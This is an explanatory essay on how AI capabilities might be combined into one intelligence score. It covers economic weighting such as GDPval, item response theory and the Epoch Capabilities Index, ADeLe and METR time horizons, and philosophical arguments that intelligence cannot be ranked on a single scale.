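Reynolds presents his numbers as a starting point. He wants researchers to weaken one ability of an AI system at a time, measure how much the others decline, and adjust the weights accordingly. Until then he would report both totals. He regards a gap between them of less than 5 points as harmless and one of more than 10 as a sign of an uneven profile. GPT-5's gap of 7 points falls in between. For now, his proposal relies on human correlations that may not hold for machines, so it needs evidence he doesn't yet have.

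### What a borrowed list leaves open

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, an audit of definitions of AGI, finds that designers who borrow a list of domains must still choose the weights and the aggregation rule, and the details of this scheme support that finding. Reynolds counts about 16 broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, while Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains. They combine processing speed and reaction speed, which the theory separates, but give long-term storage and retrieval a domain each. They weight the ten domains equally, but not the parts within them. Within reasoning, induction is worth 4 points and planning 1. Visual working memory is worth twice as much as textual working memory, partly because the reading tests already cover some of the latter. That reason is sensible, but another designer could reasonably have chosen different weights.

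The audit also questions whether the tests measure the same abilities in AI systems as in people. Long use has shown that such tests give repeatable results with people, but that doesn't settle the question. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring reading speed by how long a model takes to begin its answer after receiving a very long text. For mental imagery, they ask the model to generate pictures and short videos, which they treat as a stand-in for imagination. They acknowledge that a machine computes a picture directly, whereas a person often needs tools to produce a complicated one.

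### Weighting by economic value

Wages offer another basis for weights, because they show what people will pay to have done. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of work tasks that OpenAI built in this way. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 occupations selected together earn about $3 trillion a year.

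Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and the public subset has 220, five for each. Other experts compared each model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 test, was rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

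Economic size therefore determines which occupations enter the test but not how much each one counts in the result. An occupation with ten times the total wages of another supplies the same number of tasks. A sector with slightly less than 5 percent of GDP is excluded.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage. Using these values as weights would make a ten-hour task at $60 an hour count twelve times as much as a one-hour task at $50. These weights still wouldn't measure a task's importance to the economy, which also depends on how often people need it done.

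A later project, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. Its tasks are longer, with a median estimate of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval. According to the paper, the new set is not weighted by GDP either, and the project leaves open how much each occupation should count.

According to the audit, the main argument for economic definitions is that they measure AI's effect on work, which much of society cares about. Its main criticism of these definitions is that economic value isn't a cognitive property. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point with the iPhone, which earns billions without being generally intelligent. That example is a good objection to defining AGI by profit, but a weaker one to defining it by a broad set of paid tasks, since an iPhone can't do the work of a lawyer or an accountant.

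Wages are a poor guide to intelligence for other reasons. They reflect how scarce a skill is as well as how demanding it is, and they give no weight to unpaid work such as raising one's own children. If machines made accounting cheap, accountants' wages might fall, and accounting would then get less weight even though nobody had become worse at it. Some forecasters avoid this problem by asking whether AI could do 90 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025. GDPval also leaves out manual work and tasks that require people to communicate with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues present it as a way to anticipate economic effects, for which wages are a much more natural guide.

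### Choosing a scope and its values

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills over a scope, which is a set of tasks fixed in advance. The person doing the measuring weights each task by how much they value skill at it. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".

In the earlier example, mind A scored 8 in language and 2 in spatial tasks, while mind B scored 4 and 5. If we ignore learning efficiency, which mind ranks higher depends on what a person needs. Someone who needs help with translation might put 70 percent of the weight on language, which gives A 6.2 and B 4.3. Someone who needs help designing furniture might put 70 percent on spatial tasks, which gives A 3.8 and B 4.7. Neither person is mistaken, because they are measuring intelligence for different purposes.

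Chollet recommends the range of human tasks as the reference for AI research, but his definition of intelligence would work with other scopes. The definition makes the choice of scope explicit, which is better than using weights that only look neutral. It can't settle a disagreement between people who want different things from a mind.

### The charge of human-centredness

Human-based weights leave out abilities that humans lack. Chollet notes that intelligence tests include only tasks that people can perform, and that psychologists check these tests by how well they predict things people value, such as success at school. He also admits that humans have a poor record of recognizing intelligence in others. They notice language and tool use but tend not to count an octopus's complex, highly adaptable camouflage. An octopus would score close to zero on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues,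 most of which require language or human instructions. That score would barely measure how well it copes with life in the sea.

Chollet replies that people wouldn't be interested in a system whose abilities had no overlap with their own, and wouldn't even see it as intelligent. The first point is a fair defence of a measure designed for human use. But if people couldn't see the system as intelligent, that would be a limit of their perception and no reason to think it lacks intelligence. People can use human weights to judge which minds are useful or dangerous to them, but not to make the comparison across species that Legg and Hutter wanted.

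People also differ widely in what they need. GDPval relies on American wages and output. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and tied to a particular culture; the knowledge tests include US history and the name of the US president. They suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. Someone would still have to decide whose history counts as general knowledge, and a model trained mostly on English text could score lower if that choice changed.

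## Inferring one ability from results and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a method used by psychologists who design tests, seems to make hand-chosen weights unnecessary. It uses a statistical formula to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty from people's answers to many questions. The answers then determine each question's weight. Researchers now use IRT to compare AI models as well as people.

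### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each question one number, the difficulty b. Both lie on the same scale. The probability p of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and a second raises it to 88 percent. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model because it describes each question with a single number, its difficulty.

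The two-parameter model adds a second number for each question, its discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Raising a from 1 to 2 raises the success rate of someone one unit above the question's difficulty from 73 to 88 percent, and lowers that of someone one unit below it from 27 to 12 percent. When a is close to zero, everyone has a roughly even chance of success, so the answer reveals almost nothing about ability.

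Nobody knows any of these numbers beforehand. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) estimates them in two alternating steps. The first holds the questions' numbers fixed and finds the abilities that best fit the answers. The second holds the abilities fixed and finds the best numbers for the questions. The steps repeat until the values settle. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to fix two points on it, as with degrees Celsius. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

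### The weights inside the formula

The two-parameter model turns out to contain a weighted sum. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a test-taker of ability θ, the logarithm of the probability of a whole set of answers is

θ × Σ ar − Σ abr − Σ log(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

where each sum runs over the questions. The best estimate of θ is the value that makes this expression largest. The middle term doesn't contain θ, so it can't affect which value is best, and the last term is the same whatever the answers were. The answers therefore affect the estimate only through Σ ar, which is the number of right answers with each one weighted by its discrimination.

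In the one-parameter model every discrimination is 1, so on a given test the estimate of ability depends only on the number of right answers, and hard questions count no more than easy ones. Suppose a test has three questions with difficulties −2, 0 and 2. One person answers the two easier questions correctly and another answers the two harder ones. Both get an estimated ability of about 1.1. The second person's success on the hardest question doesn't raise their estimate above the first person's, because failing the easiest question counts against them just as much. The second set of answers is about 55 times less likely than the first, but this ratio is the same at every level of ability, so it gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

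In the two-parameter model, each correct answer is weighted by the question's discrimination, and difficulty still plays no part in the weights. If three questions have discriminations 1, 1 and 2, passing the first two gives a weighted sum of 2, and passing the first and third gives 3. If all three have difficulty 0, the estimated abilities are 0 and about 0.76, although both test-takers got two questions right. Passing only the third question also gives a weighted sum of 2, so it counts as much as the other two together.

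Difficulty matters when test-takers have faced different questions. Someone who gets half the questions right has an estimated ability of 0 if every question has difficulty 0, and 2 if every question has difficulty 2. The method is therefore attractive for AI, where old and new models have often taken different tests.

Minds A and B from the earlier example took the same tests. Suppose each test had ten questions, so A got 8 right in language and 2 in spatial tasks, and B got 4 and 5. If all the questions discriminate equally, A leads 10 to 9. If the spatial questions have a discrimination of 1.5 and the language questions 1, B leads 11.5 to 11. B comes first whenever the spatial questions' discrimination is more than a third higher than the language questions'.

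The discriminations are estimated from the test results rather than chosen by hand. A question gets a high one if the people who pass it also tend to do well on the rest of the test, so the weights depend on what the rest of the test contains. If most of the other questions are spatial, the inferred ability will be largely spatial, and the spatial questions will tend to correlate with it more strongly than the language questions do.

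The formula also shows which questions are worth asking. The information a question gives about a test-taker is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when the chance of success is 50 percent. At that point, a question with discrimination 2 is four times as informative as one with discrimination 1. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, using the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions. They chose questions for each new model according to how it had done so far. After only 16 questions, a version of IRT with several abilities predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks it hadn't been tested on, with an average error below 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that test results help predict performance on tasks outside the test.

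### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known ability estimate for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed, which applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which replaces discrimination. Ho and colleagues used average scores because developers don't publish answers to individual questions for many benchmarks. They fit the formula to benchmark scores alone, without assuming that newer or larger models are more capable.

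Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that Chollet designed.

| Capability of the AI model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
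| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common, provided other models' scores link those benchmarks. For example, an easy, a medium and a hard benchmark might each have a slope of 1. If model X scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on the medium one, the medium benchmark is one unit harder. If model Y scores 73 percent on the medium benchmark and 50 percent on the hard one, the hard benchmark is one unit harder again. A model Z that was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73 percent is then two units more capable than X. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks at once. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores outside that range give little information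 about ability. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but that both would score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics.

The weights in this index change with the capability of the model being scored. Until November 2026, Epoch AI chose the capabilities that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Under this method, a gap's influence on a model's capability is proportional to αp(1 − p), where p is the predicted score. For a model at 145, a one-point gap on ARC-AGI has about 2.6 times the effect of a one-point gap on WeirdML. For a model at 174, the formula predicts 91 percent on WeirdML and more than 99 percent on ARC-AGI, so a gap on WeirdML has over ten times the effect of the same gap on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI describes this in general terms as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal.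 This seems sensible, since a test that is trivial for a model can't measure its further improvement. But it means that the scores of two models far apart in capability depend mainly on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, breaking GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. This places Fable 5.2 further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

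These scores change slightly as new results arrive, even for a model whose own results stay the same. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's model page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 173 as the highest score of any model.

The method also changed in November. The new version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, with a probability for each value. For instance, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The new formula can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1 and 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how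 100% scores are clipped* that the results are sensitive to how this is done. The problem will grow as more models get perfect scores.

### When the test-takers define difficulty

In the ECI, difficulty means difficulty for the AI models in the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as hard if capable models can't score highly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The calculation solves for both at once, and the scores could have failed to fit the formula, so the reasoning isn't viciously circular. But the difficulty estimates still depend on which group took the tests. SimpleBench, one of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used, came out in 2024 as a test on which ordinary people beat the best AI models. Its place on the scale reflects how hard it was for AI models, and a scale built from people's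 answers might have put it much lower.

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because so few models have done well on them.

The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method, objects that scales of this kind are unstable because the group of AI models changes every few months. The team also objects to factor analysis, a related method that looks for abilities in the pattern of differences between test-takers. If every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability explains none of the differences between them and the analysis won't find it.

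The weights in IRT have a similar problem because they are estimated only from differences between models. If every model in the data scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the memory tests would not affect the ranking, however serious that weakness was.

### Difficulty fixed from outside

One response is to set each task's difficulty before looking at the test-takers' results. José Hernández-Orallo, a member of the ADeLe Team, has long favoured this approach. His C-test measures each puzzle's difficulty by the complexity of its solution. One can then plot a mind's success rate against difficulty and take the area under the curve as its ability. The area is 5 for a mind that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, and also for one that solves half the tasks at every level up to 10 and none beyond. Each stretch of the difficulty scale counts equally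 however many tasks it contains, so adding a hundred easy puzzles to the test wouldn't raise anyone's score.

Complexity is hard to calculate for tasks that aren't formal puzzles. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels", instead uses scales that experts wrote for 18 capabilities, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Each scale describes what a task at each level requires, which makes it possible to label many tasks. The ADeLe Team then plotted how often each of 15 AI models succeeded at each level. Adding a new model doesn't change the levels, so the older models keep their results.

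The team checked the scales by using them to predict which tasks each model would solve, including tasks of kinds not used to build the predictions. Given one new task that GPT-4o solves and one that it fails, the solved task has the higher predicted chance of success 85 percent of the time. For the other models, the figure is between 73 and 84 percent, and guessing would give 50. These results support the labels, since arbitrary levels would predict success much less accurately. However, most of the models tested are now old, and the team calls for new versions of the scales.

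ADeLe also needs weights to produce a single ranking, because it gives each model 18 results, and a model that is better at reasoning may be worse at attention. Experts chose the 18 scales, too. The team argues that the initial list matters little as long as one tests how well it predicts performance and keeps the capabilities that improve the prediction.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a simpler measure of a task's difficulty: how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR fits a curve like the ones above to each model's successes and failures, with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

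METR's original results showed that the length of tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these results in November with much longer tasks. They report that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and are becoming harder to measure.

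Hours are easier to understand than points on an index, and they don't depend on which AI models took the test. But human time measures difficulty for humans. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes a person a long time and a computer almost no time, so a suite with many such tasks would give machines very long horizons. Human times are also expensive to collect. Newsroom America notes that some of the human times in the latest suite are estimates. The ADeLe Team found human time very useful for predicting success, but argue that including other capabilities improves the predictions substantially.

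Estimates based on inferred difficulty and on human time have agreed fairly well so far. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models METR had tested to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly double the horizon. This agreement makes it less likely that either measure is an artifact of its method. It is weaker evidence that they measure general intelligence, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and many of the benchmarks test related skills.

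### The choice of benchmarks

In both approaches, someone still has to decide which tasks go into the test. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. These criteria are reasonable, but so are others, and the selection also depends on which benchmarks other people have built. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

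Epoch AI has shown how much the selection matters by calculating separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the procedure, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and estimates the models' capabilities again from the benchmarks in one domain. Lee compared two of the strongest models in this way:

| | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
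|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads if only software benchmarks count. Including more software benchmarks in the general index could have put Fable 5.1 first, even with the same formula.

Epoch AI's general index includes almost no benchmarks of hacking or computer defence, so Epoch had to add 34 of them to build a separate cybersecurity index. A large improvement in hacking alone would hardly change a model's general score. Anthropic calculates its own version of the general index, which includes its internal benchmarks (*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*). *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) also changes the tests, and it replaces the single ability with four.

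Ho and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on particular benchmarks by repeating the calculation 100 times with some benchmarks dropped at random. The best models' estimated progress stayed close to the original 0.55 units a year, with 95 percent of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The researchers also compared benchmarks on which the leading developers report their results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. So the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, and developers don't seem to have inflated it much by training for the tests. But a random selection from a set that leans towards mathematics will usually do so too, so dropping benchmarks at random can't show what a different set would have measured.

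A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. The ADeLe Team used their scales to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with the abilities they do measure. For nine of them, including tests based on the LSAT and the SAT, the two sets of abilities did not overlap. Someone who adds a "reasoning" benchmark to balance an index may therefore be adding weight to knowledge or attention instead.

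METR faces the same choice with its tasks. It writes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that revising them showed how important it is to define which tasks a horizon covers. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The same models would look much less impressive on a suite made up mostly of such tasks than on one made up of programming tasks with checkable answers.

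Takayama and Shimizu accept this limit in their definition of ability. They define it as performance on a specified benchmark under specified test conditions, and they caution against reading it as general intelligence. Ho and colleagues suggest that users fit the index to benchmarks they choose, or give more weight to those they find reliable or relevant. That would make the index more useful for a particular purpose, but users would again be choosing weights by hand.

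## The case against any single score

All three ways of weighting domains depend on someone's choices. Some critics think no choice is right, because one number can't measure intelligence.

### Animals that don't form a line

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the common picture of intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, that runs from small animals up to human geniuses. If that picture were right, he argues, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla, a horse and a blue whale by intelligence, but he knows of no scientific evidence for any such order. Zoologists have found remarkable differences in how animals think, and they have many measures for different kinds of thinking but no single measure for all of them.

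Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, while some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. He expects AI to add many more such mixtures of strong and weak abilities, including kinds of thinking found nowhere in nature, just as propellers and fixed wings gave us a way of flying that no animal uses. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because he thinks such minds would differ from ours without ranking above them.

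Kelly also compares intelligence to evolution. Every living species comes from three billion years of successful reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people and there is no ladder of evolution. He infers that there is no ladder of intelligence either. The comparison is weak because bacteria have been evolving for as long as gorillas and still can't do what gorillas do. His list of animals is better evidence, but it shows only that some minds are hard to rank. Kelly allows that someone might still discover a universal measure.

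### Model X and Model Y

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against what they call the linear model. A blog summary of their paper illustrates the model with a sequence in which frogs are smarter than nematodes, cats than frogs, apes than cats, and humans than apes. AI systems are supposed to move up the same scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, and point out that any mind covers only a small part of the range of possible goals and environments. Almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea, in the Earth's crust or in the middle of the sky. People can't sense electrical fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in place.

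Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to build a fair score anyway. The designer sorts all tasks into types, weights the types, measures how well a mind does at each, and combines the results, perhaps with a formula that gives a low total to any mind that does very badly at something important. Suppose this model, Model X, gives a mind a score of 3.56. They hold that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Weighting tasks by how much they matter to people favours one species, and a designer who tries to be neutral has no neutral list of tasks to start from.

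A single measurable ability behind performance in every domain would partly solve this problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a variety of more specific abilities. For example, they see no clear reason to treat recognizing objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles as parts of the same thing.

### Which rankings the argument removes

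The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A mind's intelligence depends on how well it achieves many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
2. A single score therefore requires a list of these kinds, a weight for each, and a rule for combining the results.
3. For any such choice, another is about as plausible and gives a very different result.
4. If equally plausible choices give different results, none of those results is the correct one.
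5. So no single score is the correct measure of a mind's intelligence.

Kelly's conclusion needs a sixth step, that without a correct score it is meaningless to call one mind smarter than another.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel assert the third step without building a Model Y, but real examples exist. GPT-5 scores 57 percent with equal weights and about 64 percent with Reynolds's, but a geometric mean would give it zero because it scores zero for memory storage. None of these methods ranks GPT-4 above GPT-5, though the geometric mean ties them at zero. Two models can therefore give very different numbers without reversing the order of two minds. Different numbers alone aren't a serious problem, since Celsius and Fahrenheit always agree about which of two days was warmer.

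The argument undermines rankings only if Model Y puts minds in a different order. For any scoring model, there is probably a plausible alternative that orders some pair of minds differently. It doesn't follow that plausible models differ on the order of every pair.

Adding a third mind, C, to minds A and B from the earlier example shows the difference. A scored 8 in language and 2 in spatial tasks, B scored 4 and 5, and C scored 1 and 3. Suppose reasonable people disagree about the weights, but all think a point of language is worth between half a point and two points of spatial skill.

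| Pair | Difference in scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | B is ahead in both domains | B ranks higher under any positive weights |
| A and C | A is 7 ahead in language and 1 behind in spatial tasks | A ranks higher unless a point of language is worth less than a seventh of a spatial point |
| A and B | A is 4 ahead in language and 3 behind in spatial tasks | A ranks higher only if a point of language is worth more than three quarters of a spatial point |

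The disagreement leaves A and B unranked, but everyone can agree that both are ahead of C. A is ahead of C without dominating it, since C is better at spatial tasks, because no one in the group accepts the extreme weights that would reverse their order.

Economists have long reasoned this way about welfare. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) says we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without an exact way to compare one person's happiness with another's. He calls this partial comparability, and says that quite limited amounts of it are often enough to reach a decision.

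Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept at least one comparison of this kind, writing that chess machines and autonomous vehicles are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They define a mind as having more general intelligence if it can achieve a wider range of goals, so they have ranked people above chess machines in general intelligence without settling the weights. They call chatbots only arguably narrower than people, depending on how one divides up tasks and environments.

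The argument depends on which measures count as plausible. Someone could count every chess opening as a separate kind of task and conclude that a chess program has a very wide range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel presumably reject that measure as implausible, and most people would agree. But a standard that excludes such measures also limits how far the remaining ones can disagree, so some rankings hold under all of them. Without any standard, Chilson and Schwitzgebel couldn't claim that Model Y is as plausible as Model X.

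### Healthier and smarter

Like intelligence, many ordinary concepts depend on several underlying dimensions. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, list democracy, biodiversity, inequality and welfare among them. A country's level of democracy depends on its elections, its courts and its protection of civil liberties, and there is no agreed formula for combining these. It is still meaningful to call Norway more democratic than North Korea, so the lack of a formula does not make comparison meaningless.

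D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, explain how such comparisons can be true. In any conversation, only some ways of combining the dimensions are acceptable. "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way, definitely false if it is false under every one, and neither if the result varies among them. Suppose Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse than Bill's. If her heart is also worse, she is less healthy than he is. If her heart is much better, she is healthier. It is unclear who is healthier in a range of cases between these two, and that range has no sharp boundary at either end.

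There are two ways to understand the unclear cases. If "healthier" is vague, either Suzy is at least as healthy as Bill or Bill is at least as healthy as Suzy, but nothing settles which. If "healthier" is incomplete, neither is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards vagueness, though their theory allows for both. Either way, the clear cases are unaffected, so mind A is still more intelligent than mind C.

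Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, gives the critics more support. He argues that no one can measure a quantity of health, because its dimensions have no common measure. He compares health to a basket of goods, which is larger than another basket only if it contains at least as much of everything. Applied to minds, this rule would rank one above another only if it did at least as well in every domain, so A and C could not be ranked. But the rule seems too strict even for health. It implies that a person with mild hay fever is no healthier than someone with severe heart failure and no allergies. D'Ambrosio and Hedden likewise find it implausible that so many pairs could not be ranked.

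Hausman thinks that people can still judge how good or bad a state of health is, just as they can value a basket of goods without knowing its "size", and that health economists can use these values as their measure. The equivalent for intelligence is to weight abilities by how much people value them. Hausman also discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection that the harm of an illness depends on circumstances. Asthma is less bad for people with good housing, and blindness is less bad for those with access to the internet. The value of an ability varies in the same way, so being quick at mental arithmetic matters less to someone with a calculator.

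### The critics' best reply

The critics can accept these clear cases and still reject a single score. A partial ranking puts A above C without measuring the gap between them, and it can't place every mind on one line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude only that general intelligence can't be reduced to "a single linear quantity" without arbitrary choices, and a partial ranking is consistent with that. It also supports their point about forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because a curve showing exponential growth in intelligence needs a scale on its vertical axis, which a partial ranking doesn't provide.

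Critics of a single score can add that people seldom want one for clear cases, such as comparing a person with a chess program. People want one for an AI system that is far better than they are at some things and worse at others, where plausible weights are most likely to produce different rankings. D'Ambrosio and Hedden mention in passing that someone with extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning would be quite unusual. If most people's abilities are fairly even, the word "intelligent" can work well for people without anyone deciding how much each ability counts, but that decision matters for machines with very uneven abilities.

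This reply is strong, but it depends on facts about the minds being compared. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. As those advantages become fewer and smaller, fewer plausible weightings will leave it unclear which is smarter. The reply therefore can't support Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

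### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to replace the line from narrow AI to superintelligence with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. A mind is familiar to the extent that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same mechanisms. They call AI strange because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain, and makes mistakes that few people would make.

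When an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat the mistake as a blind spot, comparable to a person's susceptibility to optical illusions. If intelligence were a single quantity, the mistake would have to mean that the classifier was far below human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers fooled by images that look normal to people were responding consistently to features that people can't see. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad abilities. This is a reason to use many different tests, even for someone who wants a single score.

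But familiarity also has many dimensions, including a mind's speed, shortcuts, architecture and learned habits. Hedden and Nebel note that the philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted whether overall similarity makes sense, because no one can combine so many respects of similarity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless rank dogs as more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and call AI "the strangest intelligence we have yet to encounter". These judgments are reasonable, and again show that people can rank clear cases without agreeing on weights.

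### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose a different replacement. Their group includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has argued publicly with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether human intelligence is general. They think it isn't. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily. (The example also shows how easy ranking can be within one domain, where the program is better than Carlsen and Carlsen is better than nearly everyone else.)

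They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they find that the common definitions fail:

- **Consistent:** Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult fails because human abilities aren't truly general. Chollet's definition fails because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.
- **Feasible:** Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no machine with finite resources could do well in such a vast range of environments.
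- **Assessable:** OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, fails because testing it would take an ever-growing set of tasks.

The complaint about consistency is mostly about the word "general", since Hendrycks and colleagues could rename their score without changing the numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. That is fair, but it isn't an objection to the measurement. The complaint about feasibility depends on treating Legg and Hutter's measure as a target, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it.

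They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They favour specialized systems, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of general-purpose methods, and argue that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and fold laundry.

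The part of the definition that covers human tasks needs no weights, because a system that could exceed people at every task would score higher than them under any weighting. But elsewhere Goldfeder and colleagues limit the requirement to "anything important that we can do", and they count tasks beyond human ability only if those tasks have "utility". These conditions give some tasks a weight of zero. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined utility or said how to determine a task's importance. Economic value and societal agreement are possible answers, but the researchers leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

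SAI's metric, the speed of adaptation, also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose one system learns to fold proteins in 10 days and laundry in 100, while another needs 40 days for each. With equal weights, the first takes 55 days on average and the second takes 40, so the second adapts faster. If proteins get 80 percent of the weight, the first system's average falls to 28 days and it becomes the faster one. Without task weights, SAI can't be used to rank these two systems, so it doesn't meet the requirement that a definition be assessable.

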